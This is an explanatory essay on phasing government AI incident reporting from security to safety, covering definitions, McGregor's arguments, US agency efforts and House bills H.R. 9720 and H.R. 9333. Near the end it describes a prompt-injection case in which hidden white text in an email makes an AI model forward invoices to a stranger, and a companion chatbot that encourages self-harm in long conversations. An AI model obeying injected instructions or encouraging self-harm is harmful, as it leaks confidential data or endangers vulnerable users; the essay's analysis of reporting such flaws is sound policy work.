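# Expanding government AI incident reporting in phases, from security to safety

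## What security and safety incidents are, and who collects them

AI incident reporting collects accounts of events in which an AI system did harm or nearly did, so that developers, governments and researchers can prevent a repeat. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long had such reporting systems, but they are new for AI, and governments are still deciding what to collect. One proposal is to expand government reporting in phases. An agency would first take reports of AI security incidents, which are attacks on AI systems. Once it had the capacity, it would add reports of AI safety incidents, in which an AI system does harm without any attacker.

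### The basic terms

A single product can illustrate both safety and security incidents. In the OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*, Kathrin Grosse, who works on AI security, and Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, describe a facial-recognition system that fails to recognize people with certain features as human. Other people deliberately change their features so that the same camera overlooks them when it guards a house. Suppose that the camera also controls the lock on the front door.

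| Term | Meaning | The camera at the door |
|---|---|---|
| AI flaw | A condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed | The camera often fails to register certain faces as human |
| Vulnerability | A weakness in a system that an attacker could exploit | Face paint in a certain pattern hides a visitor from the camera |
| Near miss | An event that could have become an incident but did not | A painted burglar gets past the camera, and a passing neighbour scares him off |
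| AI security incident | A harmful event in which someone attacks, exploits or deceives an AI system | The burglar gets past the camera and robs the house |
| AI safety incident | A harmful event caused by an AI system without an attacker | The camera does not recognise a resident, who spends a winter night outside and falls ill |

"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, uses it for problems whether or not they involve malice or have already caused harm. It defines "vulnerability" and "hazard", the term safety engineers prefer, identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Security professionals and safety engineers are often describing the same weakness, but "vulnerability" implies that someone may try to exploit it.

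The AI Incident Database counts an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

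Official definitions often leave out near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" both require harm that has already happened. The paper also found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. That is a large omission if AI resembles medicine. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

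The meaning of "safety" also varies between texts. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a type of attack, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) that results in death or injury. Wei and Heim treat rights incidents, such as discrimination by an AI system, as a separate group, while the EU AI Act covers violations of fundamental rights under the same reporting duty as deaths and injuries.

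### Was there an attacker?

Grosse and McGregor regard security as the part of safety that involves an adversary, so they classify an AI incident as a security incident if an attacker caused the harm. Many harmful events have no adversary. Lettuce, for example, can kill someone even when nobody has tampered with the food supply.

Whether an incident involves an adversary affects what the recipient of a report should do with it. Wide publicity about a weakness helps defenders if attackers already know of it, but if hardly anyone knows, publicity before a fix is ready helps attackers. Security specialists therefore practise coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell those who can fix a vulnerability and tell the public once it is safe. After an accident, there is usually no adversary to keep the news from, and other operators need it to avoid the same mistake.

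Several of the real incidents that Grosse and McGregor cite are easy to classify as security or safety. PetaPixel's *Traffic Camera Mistakes Woman for Car, Issues Ticket to Car Owner* (2021) reports that David Knight received a £90 fine for driving in a bus lane in the English city of Bath, 120 miles from his home. The photograph on the notice showed a woman on foot, wearing a shirt with the word KNITTER across the front. Her bag strap seems to have obscured part of the word, and the camera read the result as Knight's number plate, KN19TER. The local government agreed to cancel the fine. This was a mild safety incident, since nobody had set out to fool the camera. Grosse and McGregor also classify as accidental a case in which an Alexa voice assistant recommended a dangerous TikTok challenge to a ten-year-old girl.

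The theft from AIXBT, an autonomous AI agent that trades cryptocurrency, is just as clearly a security incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* reports that an attacker got into the agent's dashboard in the early hours of 18 March 2025 and queued two fraudulent prompts, and the agent transferred 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, out of its wallet.

Attackers can also cause a security incident without breaking into a system. Google image searches for "Jewish baby strollers" once returned rows of portable ovens, an allusion to the Holocaust. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1057*, users of the forum 4chan allegedly caused this through a coordinated campaign. Press accounts describe people tagging abusive images with innocent keywords until the search engine picked them up. Grosse and McGregor list this as a security incident because people deceived the system. But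 a member of the public who reported the page would have seen only offensive results, which a badly designed ranking system could also produce, and Google was still investigating when the press covered the story. It may take an investigation to establish whether there was an attacker. Grosse and McGregor therefore want a clear route for moving a case first logged as a safety incident to the security side.

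Face-swapping cases are harder to classify. Grosse and McGregor's security examples include the use of face-swap software to defeat facial recognition and commit fraud in China. In one such case, from Nanjing, a court convicted a man in October 2024 who had obtained more than 1.95 million pieces of personal data and used face-swap software to pass a financial platform's facial check. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1163* records that he got into 23 people's payment accounts and made purchases with one linked bank card. The crime involved two AI systems, and the database lists both as implicated. The man deceived the facial-recognition system, which makes the event a security incident, but as far as the record shows, the face-swap program worked as intended. The database's automatic classifier put the case under fraud and misuse, although it had put the AIXBT theft under attacks on AI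 systems.

The attacker test works poorly when no facial check is involved. Suppose a swindler clones a voice and talks a victim into sending money. The swindler has attacked a person, using an AI system that worked properly. No one attacked, exploited or deceived that system, so the event is not strictly an AI security incident, but it is not really an accident either, because the swindler intended the harm. Atherton and McGregor deal with this by treating misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways of looking at an event, so one record can fall under several.

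Elsewhere McGregor treats misuse as a separate group, but in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), McGregor (2026) proposed a rule that would classify some misuse as security incidents. If someone gets a company's hosted model to comply with a request it is supposed to refuse, that is a security incident. A fake video would therefore count as one if a user got a commercial service to make it despite the service's safeguards, but not if it came from an unrestricted program. The rule is workable, but it makes the classification depend on the developer's policy, even though the harm to the victim is the same in both cases.

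### From report to warning

A reporting system begins with intake, when someone uses a form, telephone line or mailbox to report what happened and which system was involved. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found forms with anywhere from 7 to 53 fields. More detail makes the later work faster, but a long form discourages people from reporting. Only 3 of the 12 channels let the reporter stay anonymous.

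Staff then triage the reports by weeding out false alarms, ranking the rest by severity and passing each to someone who can deal with it. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, one of Wei and Heim's examples, does this for many kinds of accident through a single point of contact. It sends reports of ecological damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and reports of railway accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration. AI has no standard classification to guide triage, as Sidhu and colleagues note, which makes it hard to compare how different organisations do it.

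Analysis is the search for causes. An investigator can reconstruct one event from activity logs and design records, or an analyst can compare hundreds of reports to find a pattern that no single report shows. The findings then go out as a warning to people who can act on them, such as the developer, other companies that use the same component, or the public. Publication comes last and gives researchers and other firms a lasting record. An agency that learns of an unrepaired vulnerability may warn the manufacturer at once and publish months later, but after an accident like the one in Bath it could do both on the same day.

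Governments can require reports or open a voluntary channel for them. A reporting duty specifies who must report and which events count, usually severe harms, and regulators may act on what they receive. Duties can produce many reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. But the wording of a duty can leave incidents unreported. Some US states' data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

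Voluntary reporting depends on trust. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1975 and which has received more than two million reports. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, removes identifying details from the reports, and the aviation regulator may not, with certain exceptions, use them to punish anyone. With these protections, people will describe near misses that no law would have compelled them to disclose. But the arrangement does not transfer easily. When the US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, only 23 of 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim conclude that one system can rarely serve both for learning and for holding companies to account, because the prospect of a fine discourages frank reports. They suggest that governments may need separate systems.

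Legal reporting duties cover only a small part of the AI field. The EU AI Act and SB 53 require reports of the most serious cases. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute incident data at scale does not yet exist.

### Who gathers reports now

Software security has the older and larger institutions. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is public and gives each disclosed software flaw an identifier, so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has run the list since 1999, and it has grown from 321 entries to more than 300,000 (Rijo, *CVE*, 2026). Disclosures in 2026 alone had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). In September, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set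 out a framework for improving the quality of the entries as their number rises (Mascellino, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, 2026).

In coordinated disclosure, a software vendor reserves an identifier when it has accepted a report or confirmed a flaw, and the entry becomes public later. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses the term "disclosure gap" for the days in between, when the vendor knows of the vulnerability and the public does not.

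NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details to CVE entries, such as severity scores and lists of affected products, which help security staff decide what to repair first. It previously aimed to do this for every entry. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since April 2026 the NVD has prioritized entries that meet certain criteria (NIST, 2026). It still lists the others but does not schedule them for immediate analysis.

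CVE and the NVD list vulnerabilities, not incidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that vulnerability lists describe potential weaknesses, whereas incident databases record what happened, who was affected and what the consequences were. A CVE entry can exist without anyone having been attacked. CISA takes reports of actual security incidents through a separate form.

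The AI Incident Database covers AI harms of every kind, whether or not an attacker was involved. McGregor began work on it in late 2018, using aviation's accident records as the model, and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document. The editors ask whether the document describes a specific event, whether harm or near harm occurred, and whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system. A researcher's demonstration that an attack would work does not normally qualify, though vulnerability lists routinely include such demonstrations. The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026, but fewer incidents, since several reports can describe the same event.

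The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true, and mistakes can also enter the records. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of *Incident 171*, the woman in the KNITTER shirt received the fine, but according to PetaPixel, which reproduces the notice, the car's owner did. A more serious weakness is that little information comes from inside companies. Wei and Heim observe that most of the leading contributors come from civil society and that such databases often lack the details needed to learn from a failure.

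The OECD runs a similar collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically gathers and classifies news stories. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts an event as an incident only if actual harm occurred. Both collections rely on public sources, so they omit failures known only to the company concerned.

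## The case for collecting security incidents first

Companies may have good legal reasons not to record AI failures that only they know about. In a blog post of 23 June 2026, McGregor said this largely explains why AI has nothing like aviation's accident files. He had expected companies and governments to build incident collections and share them, but eight years after he started the AI Incident Database, that had mostly not happened. He now advises governments to start by collecting reports of attacks on AI systems, where he expects much less resistance.

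### Why nobody wants to record harm

McGregor's argument starts with tort law, under which people can sue those who wrongfully injure them. A claimant who wants damages must show a harm, and can use an AI incident record as evidence because it describes the harm and often its causes. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery, so a company that keeps a frank log of its chatbot's failures may have to hand it over. The people best able to explain an AI failure therefore work for the firms with the most to lose from a written explanation. The risk is growing, because US courts have begun to treat social media platforms as products that can be defective, and McGregor thinks AI systems could be next.

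Companies do keep some material related to incidents, such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". These serve some of the same purposes as incident records, but nobody has to write down that the product hurt someone. He thinks policymakers have undervalued them.

In other fields, governments collect incident data that companies would rather not collect. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board collects reports of aviation incidents, the Food and Drug Administration collects reports of adverse drug reactions, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission collects reports of dangerous products. But a government list of AI harms could increase the liabilities of some very powerful companies, so McGregor expects a hard political fight over it. Software also lacks a precedent, since no regulator has ever had the job of systematically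 tracking the harm it causes.

### Why security looks easier

Governments have decades of experience with security data through the CVE list and coordinated disclosure. When a company learns of a flaw in its software, it can fix it before criminals find it, which also protects its customers. McGregor says people broadly see this kind of collection as serving both private and public interests, which makes it politically manageable.

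His case is also stronger because a company can blame the attacker for a security incident, although he does not make this point. When someone stole cryptocurrency from the trading agent AIXBT, its operators could present themselves as victims of theft. After the Bath traffic camera mistook a woman's shirt for a number plate, there was nobody to blame except those who built and ran the system. An attacked company can still face a lawsuit over weak safeguards, but it has less to fear from reporting the incident.

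American law already favours security reports. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that when companies share information about cyber threats, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them protection from liability, confidentiality, and some protection from antitrust law and regulators. An account of a chatbot's bad medical advice would not obviously qualify for these protections. However, the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 and was again close to lapsing in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

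McGregor also considers security reporting urgent, because AI systems are proving more vulnerable and attackers who use AI are growing more sophisticated. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, illustrates what governments can miss with an AI-driven attack in which people played only a supervisory role. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discovered the attack through its internal monitoring. CNAS concludes that AI companies and the government need to share such information. It also cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 87% of executives named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk.

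That survey measures what executives worry about, which may differ from the damage attacks have done. Urgency is a reason to collect security incidents soon, but it doesn't justify making safety incidents wait. To justify the delay, McGregor would need to show that attacks do more harm than accidents, or that an agency could not handle both. His post contains no such comparison, so his case depends mainly on politics.

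### The label and the advice to companies

McGregor asks any government that follows his advice to label the data explicitly as "AI security-incident data". He thinks this small change would settle many conflicts between people who work on security and people who work on other kinds of AI harm. The two groups have different disclosure practices and need different information from a report. Security specialists need to know how an attacker got in, while people who study accidents need to know who was harmed. If a government ran a database of "AI incidents" on security rules, the second group could reasonably object to its forms and secrecy. The narrower name avoids this because neither group has to adopt the other's methods.

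The label would also keep readers from concluding that AI systems seldom go wrong by themselves, as they might if an official list of "AI incidents" contained only attacks.

To address the same legal problem, McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liabilities. For example, if a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, the lawyers would study what happened and tell the engineers that the chatbot must refer questions about doses to a pharmacist, without giving them a file on the patient's injury. McGregor says this takes deliberate institutional design, which he is working on with the organisation Arcadia Impact.

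The arrangement could make that one chatbot safer. But the lesson would stay inside the company, so a competitor could make the same mistake, which is what the AI Incident Database exists to prevent. An injured patient might also find it harder to prove what the company knew. McGregor responds that safety depends on a blameless culture like aviation's. Reducing blame is a reasonable tradeoff if the reports reach people outside the company, but his advice to companies may not be enough to make that happen.

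### From an easier start to a second stage

McGregor does not say which agency should collect the reports, what it would cost or how long the first stage should last. He says that governments can "potentially" broaden collection to all AI safety incidents, but only after they have built the institutional capacity. He gives no test for when a government has enough capacity, and he would not oblige it to expand once it does. He praises H.R. 9333, a bill in Congress that would define the full range of incident terms and begin with voluntary measures, though he expects difficult political trade-offs over its terms and thresholds.

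McGregor's reasons support the claim that security reporting is easier to start. A phased plan also needs a second claim, that starting with security makes safety reporting more likely later, or at least no less likely, and he offers little support for it. He would make the expansion to safety depend on institutional capacity, but the obstacle he describes is that records of harm help people sue. An agency could spend five years hiring analysts, testing forms and learning to triage reports of attacks, and a record of an injury would still be just as useful to a claimant.

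Starting with security might still help safety reporting indirectly. Companies that had reported attacks for years without suffering for it might trust the same agency with safety incidents, and legislators may find it easier to widen an existing programme than to create one. But it could also make expansion harder, if companies supported security reporting on the understanding that nothing else would follow, or if legislators considered the subject dealt with.

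A government that collects reports only of attacks still learns more than one that collects none, and this is probably the best defence of McGregor's advice. But the defence assumes that the alternative is collecting nothing. If a government could have won support for collecting both kinds of incident, it would lose years of information about accidents by starting with security alone.

### A specialised system for attacks on AI

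McGregor and Grosse have also made a technical case for AI security reporting in *Mind the Gap*, a position paper written with Bieringer and other colleagues. It argues that attacks on AI need their own reporting system because general AI incident forms leave out too much. The OECD's common format, for example, has 29 fields, including who was harmed and how badly, but none for the attacker's abilities or the weakness they exploited. Someone receiving such a report could not tell which developers to warn confidentially. Of the nine incident collections the paper compares, using figures from June 2025, only one focuses on attacks on AI systems.

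The paper is just as critical of ordinary cybersecurity reporting, and describes borrowing from either tradition as "doomed to fail". A typical software vulnerability is a bug in a particular piece of code, so the vendor can fix it and users can install the fix. Many attacks on AI work through data instead. An attacker alters an image, a prompt or some of a model's training data, and hundreds of different alterations may work. The same technique can often defeat many different models, and for large models there may be no reliable defence. This complicates coordinated disclosure, because it is unclear when to publish a vulnerability if there is no fix to wait for.

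Bieringer and colleagues therefore want reporting to shift to the weaknesses that attackers actually exploit, since almost every model has known weaknesses and a list of them would add little. Organisations could pool harmful inputs and release them in batches, so that all developers could use them to harden their next models. The reports would need to be machine-readable, because attacks on AI could produce far more incidents than software bugs do.

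Confidentiality is harder to deal with. A company can rarely let outsiders inspect the model that an attacker exploited, because the model is valuable intellectual property. The paper suggests finding the cause and reproducing it on a public model. For example, if a certain string of text made a company's language model repeat sensitive training data, the company could show the same effect on an open model, and other developers could then check their own models. But this works only if the company finds the true cause, which the paper concedes may be hard or even impossible.

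These difficulties weaken one of the reasons McGregor gave in June 2026, that the institutional patterns for collecting security data were well established. He may still be partly right, because companies are used to telling others about weaknesses in confidence, and that habit could carry over to AI even if the forms, severity scores and deadlines do not. But a government that started with security would still have to build much of the system from scratch, so security reporting may be hard to run even if it is easier to get through a legislature than safety reporting.

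*Mind the Gap* also differs from the June post on who should be in charge. Bieringer and colleagues want an independent third party to receive the reports, verify them and control access to the data. They reject a national government body for this role, citing MITRE's warning that US funding for the CVE list was running out. They also reject insurance companies. They do not propose adding safety incidents later. Their paper is good support for treating attacks on AI separately, but not for making security the first phase of something larger.

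### What the US government has started

The US government has moved towards sharing AI security information without committing to a safety stage. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes an early step, a four-hour exercise at a Microsoft site in Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry worked through a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system and looked for points where they should share information. For the exercise, CISA defined an incident as something that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of connected systems and information, and disrupts the AI system's behaviour enough to require intervention. This definition does not mention an attacker, so it might also cover some malfunctions, but the exercise simulated an attack.

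CISA planned to use the lessons in a playbook for handling AI security incidents, which it released in January 2025. The playbook explains how members of the agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry and other governments, can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems. CISA (2025) also describes the protections for those who share and what the agency does with the information.

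In July 2025, the Trump administration made a more ambitious proposal. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. Existing centres of this type let companies in a sector such as water, finance or healthcare warn one another about threats. The AI centre would share information about AI security threats across all critical infrastructure, and Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first without a sector of its own. The plan's section on responding to AI failures covers standards, response teams and the sharing of vulnerability information, but the plan does not create a channel for reports of harm.

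IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, preferred to use the current network, as the title of its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* shows. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said the AI-ISAC was still "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. No public launch appears to have followed.

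The White House created a different body that summer, a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the Treasury to set it up within 30 days. By July, the administration had brought AI developers and providers of essential services together to share what they found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, checks vulnerabilities that AI tools have discovered, removes duplicates and helps to distribute repairs. It does not replace incident reporting, and organisations under attack should still use the existing channels, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. On 12 November, a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies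 and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes.

McGregor recommended that governments collect cases in which an AI system is the target, like the AIXBT theft. Gold Eagle instead deals with weaknesses that AI finds in software of all kinds, and the task force was discussing attacks carried out with AI. The AI-ISAC would have come closer to McGregor's recommendation, since Nextgov describes it as a channel for incident reports tied to AI systems, as well as for vulnerabilities and threat intelligence.

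It is also unclear which agency would run such a collection. CISA is an obvious candidate, and an August proposal would make it the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centres (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). By November, however, the White House had left CISA out of public discussions about its AI task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

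## The bills in Congress that would build reporting in stages

Two House bills would put NIST in charge of AI reporting, with CISA as an adviser. Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, was the lead sponsor of both. H.R. 9720, which she introduced in September 2024, expired when that Congress ended. H.R. 9333, from June 2026, has passed committee without opposition but will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

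Both bills would build reporting in stages, but their stages differ from McGregor's. He would have governments collect reports of attacks first and accidents later. Under the bills, NIST would start with weaknesses in AI systems and would only study whether to collect reports of incidents, with or without an attacker.

### H.R. 9720: security vulnerabilities first

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) had two main parts. The first would have prepared the NVD for AI. NIST would have worked out which AI security vulnerabilities did not suit the NVD and found other ways to manage them. It would also have supported technical standards for handling AI vulnerabilities and begun updating the NVD to include those vulnerabilities "to the greatest extent practicable".

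The sponsors evidently foresaw part of the problem that Bieringer and colleagues later described, which is that many weaknesses in AI systems are not bugs that a vendor can patch. But the bill only required NIST to start the update and set no date by which the first AI vulnerability had to appear in the database.

Its definition of a vulnerability was also broad. It covered any weakness that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger, and threat sources included situations that might trigger a weakness by accident. For example, if a medical chatbot recommended a dangerous dose whenever a user misspelled the name of a certain drug, the fault might have qualified even though nobody had attacked the chatbot, because the misspelling triggered a weakness.

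The bill's second part would have had NIST convene companies, researchers, non-profits, standards bodies and federal agencies to consider voluntary reporting of "substantial" AI security and safety incidents. The group would have worked out how to distinguish the two kinds, judged whether tracking them was worth the cost, and written reporting guidelines. NIST would have sent its findings and recommendations to Congress within three years of the bill becoming law. The bill did not require NIST to collect any incidents and gave it no new enforcement powers.

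The bill did not define a "substantial" incident. CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024) reports that Bill Posey, a Florida Republican who supported the bill, wanted a clearer definition. The Supreme Court had recently overturned the doctrine under which courts deferred to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and Posey thought elected members should set the limits of NIST's work.

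Supporters of the bill did not always separate attacks from accidents either. Obernolte, a California Republican who co-sponsored it, cited the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline and the hacking of the healthcare company Change Healthcare. He also cited an accident, in which a bug at the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world.

Everything in the bill depended on Congress funding it. This was an obstacle because NIST was already struggling to run the NVD. In February 2024 it had temporarily stopped adding details to new entries, which the programme's manager, Tanya Brewer, blamed on budget cuts, flat staffing and a large volume of email. Ross acknowledged the funding problem in committee and said she and her colleagues were looking for a solution.

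The new work would have cost only $3 million over 2025–2029, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), which estimated that NIST would need three employees at about $250,000 each per year. That estimate covers definitions, standards, changes to the NVD and a study. It gives little indication of the cost of running an incident reporting system, which would need people to triage and investigate the reports.

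The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9720 by voice vote on 25 September 2024, five days after its introduction. Ross hoped for help from the Senate, where Mark Warner and Thom Tillis had introduced a companion bill, the Secure AI Act, in May. Axios (2024) reported that Obernolte promised to fight for time on the House floor. But the last action listed in Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) is the committee vote, and AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024).

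The proposal came back in April 2026, when Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, included it in the American Leadership in AI Act. Congresswoman Deborah Ross's office described the act as a package of more than 20 bipartisan bills. Two months later, Ross introduced a different design.

### H.R. 9333: AI flaws first

Ross introduced H.R. 9333 on 18 June 2026 with Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had co-sponsored the 2024 bill. The official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), describes the bill's purpose as a programme for voluntary reporting of AI flaws. A week later the committee replaced the original wording with a substitute text from Ross. The details below come from that version, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026).

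The main change from 2024 is the word "flaw", which the bill uses as broadly as Longpre and colleagues do. A flaw need not involve malice or harm, and the policy it breaches can be explicit or implicit. The door camera's failure to register certain faces would count as a flaw, and so would its vulnerability to face paint.

NIST would have to create a national database of these flaws or adapt an existing one, such as the NVD. It could run the database itself or choose a university, a research institution or a group of them to run it. It would also convene outside experts to define terms, classify flaws as security-related or safety-related, develop ways to rank them by severity, and decide when to make them public. Reporting would be voluntary, and the text does not restrict it to developers.

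The database is the more immediate part of the bill, but it has no deadline of its own. NIST would have to describe it in a report to Congress within three years of enactment, which implies that it should exist by then. NIST would also have to consider future updates that might add "additional types of information". This clause is the closest the bill comes to planning an expansion of the database, but it does not mention incidents.

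A separate study covers incidents and closely follows the one in H.R. 9720. NIST would seek to convene much the same groups to consider how to define, classify and voluntarily track AI security incidents and AI safety incidents. The text omits the word "substantial", which removes Posey's objection but leaves the groups to decide how serious an incident must be. Both bills leave it to their studies to define the two kinds of incident.

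H.R. 9333 also drops two of the earlier bill's limits. It has no clause ruling out new enforcement powers, but this probably changes little because the bill creates nothing for NIST to enforce. It also does not make NIST's duties conditional on new money, which could matter more. NIST would have to carry out the programme even if Congress gave it nothing extra, and because the bill does not authorise any particular sum, the work might have to compete with NIST's other projects.

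### Which events come first

The bills' two parts can be set out as follows.

| | H.R. 9720: NVD update | H.R. 9720: incident study | H.R. 9333: flaw database | H.R. 9333: incident study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | AI security vulnerabilities | "Substantial" AI security and safety incidents | AI flaws related to security or safety | AI security and safety incidents |
| Agency | NIST, working with industry and other agencies | NIST, consulting CISA | NIST, consulting CISA; a university or research institution may run the database | NIST, consulting CISA |
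| Duty | NIST starts updating the NVD | NIST studies voluntary reporting | NIST sets up a database for voluntary reports | NIST studies voluntary reporting |
| Deadline | None | Report within three years of enactment | None for the database; report within three years of enactment | Report within three years of enactment |
| Money | Only if Congress appropriates it; estimated at $3 million for the whole bill | Only if Congress appropriates it; included in the same estimate | No sum authorised | No sum authorised |
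| Gate | Funding | Funding for the study; none for moving on to collection | None | None for moving on to collection |

In both bills, the study can begin at the same time as work on the database, so only collection happens in stages. H.R. 9720 would have had NIST record security weaknesses while it considered whether to collect incidents. H.R. 9333 would have NIST record both security and safety weaknesses during that time. Neither bill puts security incidents in an earlier stage than safety incidents.

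Neither bill says what should happen after the three years. NIST would recommend ways to collect incidents but would not be required to adopt them, and Congress might have to pass another law to make it do so.

### Two cases under H.R. 9333

A security case and a safety case help show the difference between a flaw and an incident. In the security case, a researcher finds that an AI assistant that reads a company's email is open to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI system reads and the system obeys them. A line of white text at the bottom of an email makes the assistant forward the company's invoices to a stranger.

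This counts as a flaw under H.R. 9333 because it allows a breach of the company's policy on confidential documents. The researcher could report it to the national database even though nobody had used it to steal anything. NIST or the database's operator would presumably classify it as security-related and, if the new disclosure rules followed the usual practice, withhold the details until the assistant's developer had a fix.

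Now suppose a thief discovers the same trick, obtains the invoices and uses them to divert a payment. The theft is an AI security incident. The bill would not create a place to report it, though the study would consider whether there should be one. In the meantime, the company could use CISA's existing channels for reporting cyberattacks.

The safety example is a companion chatbot, which people use for conversation and emotional support. Its developer has told it never to encourage self-harm, but a tester posing as a distressed user finds that it sometimes does after several hours of conversation. This is also a flaw because the chatbot has broken a safety policy, even though the tester was never in danger and nobody had tampered with the chatbot. The tester could report it to the same database as a safety-related flaw. Even without a written rule, the behaviour would probably violate an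 implicit policy.

If a real user then came to harm after similar conversations, that would be an AI safety incident, and the bill would again leave it to the study. A parent who wanted to report the harm to their child could not use CISA's channels instead, because there was no attack. So although H.R. 9333 treats the two kinds of incident equally, the delay would leave a larger gap for safety incidents.

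NIST might be able to narrow this gap without waiting for the study. The flaw programme includes defining "accidents", "incidents" and "adverse events" as they relate to flaws, and setting criteria for which flaws, "or associated aspects", belong in the database. On a generous reading of those terms, an entry about the chatbot could record that a user had been hurt. But a note attached to a known flaw is a poor substitute for an incident report, because people often learn that something went wrong before they know why. The parent might have only a transcript and not know whether the chatbot had malfunctioned or someone had manipulated it.

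The lack of incident reports could also make the flaw database less useful. NIST would have to help develop ways to rank flaws by severity or risk. Tests can show that a prompt injection works or that a chatbot breaks a rule in one conversation out of fifty, but not how often thieves use the trick or how many users are harmed.

### How far the bill follows McGregor's advice

McGregor published his post two days before the committee adopted the substitute. He praised the bill's attention to definitions and wrote that it would create a path to federal incident reporting. He also wrote that its voluntary start would extend security practices to AI and prepare for collecting safety data later.

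The adopted text partly fits this description, since it gives NIST a long list of terms to define and the study could lead to incident reporting. But the flaw database would accept safety-related flaws from the start, rather than adding safety data later. The security incidents that McGregor wants governments to collect first would have to wait along with all other incidents. If the bill had been in force when a thief took cryptocurrency from the trading agent AIXBT, the new database could have listed the weakness in the agent's dashboard, but NIST might still have been discussing whether to collect reports of thefts.

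McGregor's argument about lawsuits supports starting with reports of flaws more than it supports starting with reports of attacks. H.R. 9333 would give companies a national place to report the "incident analogues" they already keep, such as bug reports. A company could report that its chatbot breaks its self-harm policy in long conversations without disclosing anything about a particular user.

This protection has limits, because H.R. 9333 gives no liability protection to people or companies that report flaws. McGregor mentions that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, reached a settlement over a teenager's suicide, and that OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits. In a case like Character.AI's, a flaw report filed months before the death could help the family's lawyers show that the company knew about the danger, so a cautious legal department might still advise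 against reporting.

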